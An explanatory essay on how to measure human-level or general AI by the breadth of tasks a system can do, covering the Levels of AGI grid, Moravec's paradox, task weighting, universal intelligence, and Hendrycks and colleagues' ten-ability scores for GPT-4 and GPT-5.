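# Measuring human-level AI by the breadth of tasks, and the tasks where language models trail children and animals

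## What it means to measure intelligence by the range of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities match a person's across the range of things people can do. Researchers disagree about which person and which range. One approach is to collect many kinds of task that people can do, give them to the system, and count how many it can do. The results can look odd. In January 2026, Google's model Gemini 3 Pro had a reported score of 92.8% on MMMU, a set of some 11,500 college-level questions from 30 disciplines. But *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on counting the blocks in a drawn stack, and the best of them, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, got only about one answer in five right. The adult testers got them all right.

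Anyone who knew only the first score would have expected the second to be high. That expectation would be reasonable for a person, since someone who can pass college exams in many subjects can almost certainly count blocks. Much of the difficulty in measuring AI by its range of tasks is that we can't safely make such inferences about machines.

### Models, tests and the people they are compared with

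Gemini 3 Pro is a language model. Engineers make one by training a neural network (a program with very many adjustable values) to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. A model that also takes in images, sound or video is multimodal. A text-only model could not attempt the block drawings.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A score of 70% alone shows little about human-level ability, because people might find the items trivial or nearly impossible. Researchers also need a human baseline, which is the scores of a stated group of people on the same items under the same conditions. The choice of group matters because the same model answers can compare differently with different people's scores. Chen and colleagues had sixteen adults, each with at least a bachelor's degree, work through all 388 items of their benchmark. *Measuring Progress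 Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, proposes a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

The remaining term is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns during a test. A model that can run a calculator program or keep notes between attempts may do far better than the same model answering once from a bare prompt. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They accept that this is awkward, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures.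 If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score reflects its ability to search rather than its memory. They argue that the human participants should at least have the same tools.

Such differences also make published scores hard to compare. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI systems that act on a user's behalf, describes an open-source harness meant to address this problem. It provides a standard way to run these systems through nine benchmarks in areas from web navigation to customer service.

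### Depth and breadth

"As capable as a person" combines two claims. One is about depth, or how well a system does a given kind of task. The other is about breadth, also called generality, which is how many different kinds of task it can do. A chess program has great depth and almost no breadth. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by another Google DeepMind group (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known attempt to separate the two. It uses a grid with depth, which it calls performance, in the rows and breadth in the columns. The example systems below come from that paper and date from 2023.

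| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on short essays and simple coding | not yet achieved |
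| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (the board game Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structure); Stockfish (chess) | not yet achieved |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version, and some later papers still use that name. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes the grid more demanding than it may first appear, because the 50th percentile of people who can program is well above the 50th percentile of everybody.

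A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may perform at a higher level on some of them. The language models of 2023 therefore occupy two cells. They wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging on most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. The framework grants current systems the lowest level of AGI, but the double entry has caused some confusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for instance, presents the framework as denying them any level.

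The general column covers non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues observe that most definitions of AGI already concentrate on these, and that the physical abilities of AI systems seemed to lag behind the rest. They say physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not a condition for AGI. They allow that a system may need a body to learn some kinds of things about the world, in which case physical experience would matter on the way to AGI even though the test does not measure it. Leaving out physical tasks has a large effect on any count of tasks, and a system could in principle reach the top of the grid without being able to clear a table.

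By contrast, Morris and colleagues treat two mental abilities, learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help, as prerequisites for generality. They reason that no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it.

Morris and colleagues' grid classifies AI systems, but they propose no benchmark for testing them. They leave open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks should be mandatory whatever the total. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the framework with making generality explicit and with resisting the habit of moving a single threshold for AGI. It also finds that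 the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

The grid is also unbalanced because it has six levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general, with no level for a system that handles, say, half of what people do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) begins to fill this gap by setting out graded levels of generality for AI agents. But finer levels of generality help only if somebody has first decided what the tasks are. In March 2026, more than two years after the grid appeared, Burnell and colleagues (Morris among them) still judged that existing benchmarks did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

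### Two earlier views of what machines cannot do

Since the field began, people have argued about machines by pointing to tasks they fail at. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator could tell its typed answers from a person's. In the same essay, he addressed a family of objections that he called "Arguments from Various Disabilities", in which a critic accepts that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insists that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, and having "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". The last of these is roughly what people in the field now call breadth.

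Turing replied that critics usually offered no support for such statements, which he thought probably rested on induction from experience. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. Each serves a very limited purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, so the person concludes that machines are like that by nature. Turing thought this was a poor sample. He traced many of the limits to the very small storage of the machines people had seen, noting that until fairly recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

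This is a good answer to the claim that machines will never do a particular thing, but it does not establish that they eventually will. Turing did not claim that it did, and he admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own expectations. His warning about small samples also applies to someone who sees models overcome a handful of weaknesses in a few years and concludes that they will overcome every remaining one.

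The abilities that Turing's critics said machines would lack were mostly ones that seem lofty or intimate. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed instead that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other researchers of the 1980s, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made similar remarks, and the observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Computers were by then far better than people at arithmetic. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to a record 707 digits, which he reached in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. By 1989 a computer had calculated more than a billion digits, but no machine of that time could have crossed a cluttered room as a toddler does.

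Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Seeing, grasping and moving feel effortless because natural selection had many millions of years to refine them and because people do them unconsciously. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not especially well equipped for it. On this account, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor and possibly misleading guide to how hard it is to build into a machine. This plausibly explains why human intuitions go wrong, but it is less secure as a prediction about present-day models, because they learn their skills from data, whereas programmers in the 1980s wrote those skills by hand.

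*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes instead that the weaknesses come from gaps in the training data. This data consists largely of traces of human behaviour, such as text and images, and some of what the brain does is hard to infer from behaviour alone. Models would therefore learn badly the abilities that leave little trace. This account overlaps with the previous one, since people seldom write down skills they use without awareness, but it suggests a different remedy. If missing data is the cause, richer data should help, so the paper recommends collecting data on mental processes themselves. The explanation remains a hypothesis.

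### Why an uneven profile has no single level

Researchers call a system jagged when it scores very high on some abilities and very low on others that people find no harder. The metaphor comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI help substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other forms of unevenness in the literature: larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on particular benchmarks, extra reasoning steps can lower accuracy, and performance can collapse as problems of the same kind become more complex.

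People are also better at some tasks than others, but their scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so an employer or a university can learn a good deal from a single exam. For AI systems, one result is a much weaker guide to another, even when the questions are similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes local errors that are hard for a user to foresee, where a small change in phrasing or formatting turns a correct answer into a confident mistake. A system can therefore have a high average score and still be hard to rely on for any particular request.

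The same unevenness undermines the idea of one human level. Suppose a test covers ten tasks. System A scores at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on every task, while System B scores at the 95th percentile on six and at the 5th on the other four. Their averages are almost equal, at 60 and 59. If a system must reach a level on "most" tasks, and "most" means more than half, A is Competent and B is Expert. If the requirement is nine tasks in ten, A is still Competent but B falls short of Competent. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on a threshold that Morris and colleagues deliberately left unset. Under any threshold, the single label doesn't show that B is worse on four tasks than almost anyone with the skill.

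One response is to publish the whole profile. Morris and colleagues recommend that the documentation for leading models describe the mixture of levels, and Burnell and colleagues propose plotting a system against the human distribution separately for each of ten mental faculties. In Burnell and colleagues' view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. They acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how much such a weakness would matter in practical use.

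Even with a profile, researchers still have to choose which people to compare a model with, and definitions of AGI differ widely on this. Of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), one requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires better performance than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. A 2025 definition that comes with a score across ten abilities uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The same model could meet one of these definitions and fall far short of the others.

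A claim that a system has reached some level of AGI is easier to refute than to prove. Morris and colleagues point out that refuting it only requires tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Those tasks make up the system's failure set. No finite test can prove that the set is empty, though Morris and colleagues suggest that at some point the undiscovered failures would be too specialised to matter in practice. Much therefore depends on whether breadth can be measured in a way that does not simply reflect the tester's choice of tasks and people. It also matters what the failure sets of current models contain, including tasks that young children and animals manage, and whether those sets are shrinking with new models or new failures keep replacing old ones.

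## Choosing which tasks to count

A breadth score is a weighted average of a system's results on a list of tasks, where the tester chooses the tasks and how much each one counts. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality in this way, as its expected performance on a random task from a stated population of tasks. The score is the sum of w(t) × s(t) over all tasks t, where s(t) is the model's result on task t, from 0 to 1, and w(t) is the share of the population that t makes up. The tester sets these shares under this definition, and they can change the score a great deal.

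### How dividing a task changes the score

The same model can get very different scores depending on how abilities are divided into tasks, even if none of the divisions is mistaken. Suppose a tester counts ten tasks equally, and the model passes all of them except reading drawings, so it scores 90%. A colleague thinks "reading drawings" is too coarse and replaces it with ten tasks, such as counting blocks, following a line through a tangle and matching a shape to its rotated copy. The model fails all ten, so it passes 9 tasks of 19 and scores 47%. Another colleague keeps reading drawings as one task but divides essay writing, which the model can do, into ten kinds of essay. The model then passes 18 tasks of 19 and scores 95%.

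Counting each of the ten drawing tasks as a tenth of a task would bring the score back to 90%, but somebody would then have to justify giving drawing a tenth of the total.

The choice of tasks can also affect which model ranks higher. Dhar and colleagues compared results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, with results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other.

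Dhar and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by sorting tasks by difficulty and plotting how often a model succeeds at each level. Two models with the same average can have very different curves, since one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They consider a model more general if its successes are grouped at the easy end of the difficulty scale, with none beyond that group. They measure this as 1 divided by the spread of the successes along the scale.

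The curve shows something that can't be seen in the average, but each point on it is still an average over the tasks at that level, so dividing a failed task into ten can move the curve too. The formula also gives a generality of about 3.5 to a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, but only about 0.11 to one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The second model can do everything the first can and much more, so the generality figure makes sense only alongside a measure of overall ability.

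### An average over every possible task

Another approach is to count every task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea, drawn from a survey of some 70 definitions, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, so almost any game, puzzle or exam can be treated as an environment. In one example, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair but may not be if they are heavily biased, and an intelligent player notices the bias and changes strategy.

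Their measure adds up an agent's rewards over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.)
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
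- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

Simple environments weigh more for two reasons. The first is that there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight in an average, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) also explains. The second is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. An intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong even though the evidence does not exclude it. The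 weights make agents gain, on average, from betting on the simpler pattern, as Legg and Hutter intend.

The measure captures breadth, but not breadth across the tasks people do. It gives sensible results for simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment but is useless elsewhere, so it scores below a crude program that only records which actions have been rewarded. But Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score not far below people.

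Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A shorter candidate program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and offers an approximation. Another option is to replace K with Leonid Levin's measure, which is computable because it also takes running time into account. José Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure in the C-Test, a set of letter sequences graded by complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but it tests only the recognition of patterns in sequences, a small part of what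 an agent would face across all possible environments.

The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine. A reference machine is in effect a programming language, and a language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in very few bits. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but the weights depend exponentially on K, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, and suggest limiting how complex the machine may be.

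In the extreme case, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), one can pick any single environment and find a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue scores near the top. So a measure meant to avoid choosing tasks still requires choosing a reference machine, which can have the same effect.

### What the no-free-lunch result implies

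David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the "no free lunch" theorems in 1997. According to these theorems, every learning method has the same expected error on cases it has not seen, when that error is averaged over all possible problems with each weighted equally. For example, suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, so that there are eight possible rules. Once a learner has seen the answers for two inputs, two rules remain, and they give different answers for the third. If those two rules are equally likely, no method of guessing can beat chance, however regular the first two answers look.

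An equal average over all conceivable tasks doesn't distinguish good learners from bad ones, so any informative breadth score must give some tasks more weight than others. This doesn't rule out broadly capable systems, because the tasks that people and machines actually meet are not an even mixture of all possible rules, most of which have no pattern to find. Legg and Hutter similarly reply to critics who cite the no-free-lunch theorem against universal intelligence that the theorem does not apply because their weights are not equal.

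Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the theorem makes any definition of AGI covering everything computable unfeasible. They also argue that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This second argument doesn't come from the theorem, and it assumes that every task needs its own share of resources, whereas a system that has learned to read can use that skill in thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Experiments are needed to find out how much a system loses by being broad, because the theorem doesn't settle it.

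### Drawing a sample from what people do

If some tasks must count more than others, a test of human-level ability can weight tasks by their role in human life. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a system with human-level AI "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". This employment test is attractive partly because official classifications of occupations already exist, so the tester does not have to invent a list. Tasks can be weighted by the number of workers, their hours or their wages, but these measures give different results. Surgery, for example, counts for more by wages than by headcount.

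OpenAI's charter has a related definition of AGI, as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object that a tester would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks. A bigger problem for measuring human breadth is that pay depends partly on scarcity. Hardly anyone earns a living by counting blocks in a drawing, because nearly everyone can do it. The employment test can therefore miss the kind of task on which models have done surprisingly badly. It also leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. And if software does a job so cheaply that nobody pays a person to do it, the job drops off the list, although people can still do it.

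Lists of mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, can include skills that nobody pays for. The 2025 definition of AGI, which gives a score across ten abilities, uses such a list, and Burnell and colleagues propose another with ten faculties. The risk is that a few test items will be treated as evidence of a whole ability. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests rest on the assumption that the person is not just a collection of special-purpose methods for answering test questions. This is safe to assume of a person, or even an ape, but not of a computer. They cite a 2003 paper on a program that could pass IQ tests, and note that such a program might be next to useless at anything else. The lists may also not include, as a separate ability, a skill that almost everyone has to the same degree, because psychologists derived many of the headings from differences between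 people's scores.

Some recent tests use a third source of tasks, games that people have made for each other. Games come with rules and scoring, and many require perception, planning and guessing what another player will do. The Turing Ratio, proposed in 2002, would rate AI systems across tasks and games through pairwise comparisons, much as chess players are rated. The proposal explicitly left open which tasks to include and how broad and important each one was. Games also tend to be enjoyable and quick to score, so they cover little of what is involved in nursing a patient or settling a family quarrel.

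These sources leave out different tasks, so doing well on all of them would be better evidence that a system has human breadth than doing well on paid work alone.

### Grading generality in degrees

Morris and colleagues' grid has two columns for breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, instead proposes five degrees of generality above zero. Its examples date from April 2025.

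| Degree | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | none |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | none |
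| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | none |

The lower degrees are fairly easy to apply. A system that plays only Go is clearly narrower than one that can steer, read traffic signs and plan a route. But G.3 is very wide. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a browser and carry out long sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record these differences on separate scales for autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of a system's goals. This keeps breadth distinct from the other properties, but it also means that models can improve a good deal without moving up the generality scale.

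G.4 has the same problem with dividing tasks, because whether a system handles "the majority" of domains depends on how many there are. If the tasks in the earlier example were domains, the model would handle nine of ten and qualify. If the colleague then split drawings into ten domains, the model would handle nine of 19 and drop to G.3. G.5 requires a system to handle everything, so the number of domains doesn't matter, but no individual person could meet that standard.

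### Objections to a human yardstick

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that generality exists only relative to a task distribution, meaning a set of tasks and the share of each. The proof uses a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system meets the standard if the distribution consists entirely of the first task and fails if it consists entirely of the second. A system required to do well under every possible distribution could score no higher than it does on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until somebody states the tasks, their shares, the scoring and the resources the system may use.

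This is right, and the drawings are an example. But Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, while the theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the standard tolerates. An arbitrarily small change can make a system fail the standard only if the system is already at the limit. Suppose the standard allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. Moving 1% of the weight to tasks it fails can raise its failure rate to 3% at most, so it still passes.

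Majumdar also rejects "human-level" as a baseline, arguing that people differ too much in skills, schooling and access to tools to provide one reference point, and that what they are good at reflects the particular circumstances they have adapted to. The variety among people is a reason to state which people a test uses. The narrowness of human skill would be a problem for measuring generality in the abstract, but not for testing whether a system can do what people do. A consumer price index has a similar limitation, since no basket of goods is correct for every household. Statisticians weight the goods by what households spend on them, and the result is meaningful because it is clear what the basket represents.

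Goldfeder and colleagues would object to choosing tasks based on human abilities, because they regard people as specialists who overlook their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, and many animals can do things that people cannot, such as echolocate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

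That answer is true, but it counts all functions alike, including the vast number with no pattern or use. How narrow people seem depends on how much weight those functions get. Goldfeder and colleagues don't want to count them either. Their alternative target, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria for "useful" but don't define it, so a tester would still have to choose and weight the tasks. The target also still includes the full range of tasks people can do.

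There is a good case against treating human breadth as the goal of AI research. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins is valuable even if it can't fold laundry, and a test made only of human tasks would miss abilities that no person has. But for judging whether a system is as broadly capable as a person, the right sample is one weighted by what people do. The weights could be based on hours spent, wages or the share of people who can do a task, and these can give different scores. If testers publish the result for each task along with the average, readers can apply their own weights and check whether the claim of human-level breadth still holds.

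## Scoring a model across ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems across ten mental abilities and counts a system as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both range and skill. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, led the group behind the paper. The group took its list of abilities from psychology, where researchers have spent more than a century working out how people's scores on different mental tests relate to each other.

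### The theory behind the list

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, history, mentally rotating shapes and mentally folding paper. Those who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at history, and those who are good at rotating are also good at folding, but the links between the two pairs are weaker. Factor analysis would then sort the tests into two groups, and a psychologist might label the underlying abilities general knowledge and visual processing.

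Based on many such studies, the theory arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples or linking a name to a face. The middle level groups these into broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and speed. The top level is a single general factor, g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, openly or implicitly, although some psychologists dispute parts of it.

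Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the middle level into ten domains worth 10% each, and divide each domain's share among narrower abilities. They describe the tasks, give examples and name some existing benchmarks with pass marks, so that anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed set of questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the score, but it also means that two graders could give the same model different totals.

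Hendrycks and colleagues defined the 100% mark rather than deriving it from tests of a group of people. They say it stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. They weight the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that their examples suit English speakers.

### Two domains in detail

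Reading and writing is one of GPT-5's strongest domains. It has four parts:

- **Letters (1%).** The model has to find the missing letter in "do_r" or count the r's in "raspberry". GPT-4 got no credit. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so spelling is less visible to them than it is to a reader.
- **Reading (3%).** There is a point each for sentences, paragraphs and documents. One sentence says that a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because it was too large, and the model has to say what was too large. The document test requires more than 55% on a benchmark of long texts, and invented statements in fewer than 1% of answers on another test. GPT-4 got two points and GPT-5 all three.
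- **Writing (3%).** The tasks run from one sentence containing "ocean", "moon" and "tide" to an essay on remote work. A mark of 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, is enough for all three points. Both models got them.
- **English usage (3%).** The model judges whether sentences are grammatical and finds typing errors, first in a paragraph and then in a document of several pages. GPT-4 got one point and GPT-5 three.

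GPT-5 scores 10%, compared with 6% for GPT-4. A model can earn full marks for essays without writing excellently, and one that writes far better than the pass mark requires gets no extra credit. The total therefore cannot measure how far a model exceeds people at anything.

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and change it, is a much weaker domain for both models.

| Material | Worth | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
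|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2% | Put a few words in alphabetical order; add a number to a list and then reverse the list | 2% | 2% |
| Sound | 2% | Say whether two sequences of tones are the same; repeat a sentence in a deeper voice and as a question | 0% | 0% |
| Images and video | 4% | Recognise pictures from an earlier set; remove one bird from a photo; keep track of directions in a filmed room; answer questions about a film of up to three hours | 0% | 1% |
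| Combinations | 2% | Recall which word went with which picture; watch a stream of images while listening to sounds, and report when either matches the item two steps back | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 got full marks for holding text in mind but lost six of the eight points in this domain that depend on sound, images or video. Much of the domain therefore tests which media a model can handle. A model that cannot hear loses points here, under auditory processing, and for the spoken items under speed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks combine several abilities, but the total still counts some weaknesses more than once.

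### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models: GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. They ran GPT-5 in its automatic mode, which sets how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI and other developers have since released stronger models, so GPT-5's scores show what a leading model could do in late 2025.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
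|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total also appears as 58% because a summary table by Hendrycks and colleagues gives it 5% for working memory. The detailed working memory scores add up to 4%, which makes the total 57%.

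GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from mathematics and reasoning, and twelve came from visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve images and sound. Those twelve points show that OpenAI had extended the model to new media as well as improving its thinking. GPT-5 still scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes. This is consistent with Gemini 3 Pro's later trouble counting blocks.

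Speed did not improve. Both models read, write and do sums quickly, but neither got any credit for reaction times or for moving a pointer. Memory retrieval did not improve either, staying at 4%. Both models could quickly list uses for a pencil, but they got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One of the test questions is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, though he never fought there.

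### Memory storage and the ways around it

Long-term memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into linking unrelated things (4%), remembering the gist of stories and events (3%) and remembering things exactly (3%). A user might ask the model for the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a novel draft it read the day before, or a balance sheet laid out by a standard they discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts.

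A language model can refer to material from many pages earlier in a long project because that material is still in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. If a user pastes a whole set of program files into the window, the model will seem to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength in one ability covers for a weakness in another. But processing so much text takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they argue that it will not work for tasks that build up days or weeks of material. They suggest that a real memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's internal values as it gains experience.

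They make a similar argument about search. A model invents fewer facts when it can look them up, but this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. Looking up the date of a battle doesn't help it remember what a user asked for last week.

Whether these workarounds should count depends on what the score is for. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing a system with its tools. A system that keeps notes on past conversations and rereads them might answer many of the memory questions correctly, which is enough for a user who only wants the right answer. The objection by Hendrycks and colleagues is strongest where the workaround fails,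 as when the notes become too long to read or the system has to improve at a skill and not just recall a fact. Their own rules on tools vary by item, allowing search for questions about current affairs but not for common sense.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such gaps. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which they say would be a form of amnesia that severely limited it. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

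### Averages and weakest abilities

A different way of combining the ten scores could make the gap visible in the total itself. In a plain average, ten points gained in mathematics make up for ten points lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because the abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs a lasting store. He proposes using the generalised mean, a family of averages in which one number, p, controls how far strong scores can offset weak ones:

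AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s_n are the scores on the n abilities, each as a percentage of full marks.
- p = 1 gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean.
- p = 0 needs a separate rule, the geometric mean. It multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root.
- p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score.

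For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18. Fourati doesn't pick one value of p. He integrates over the range from −1 to 1 and divides by its length:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The integral is the average height of the curve of AGI_p as p changes. An uneven system scores well at p = 1, but its score then drops steeply, so its integral is low. The calculation uses GPT-5's scores from the summary table, with 5% for working memory, so it starts from 58%.

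| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Integral from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

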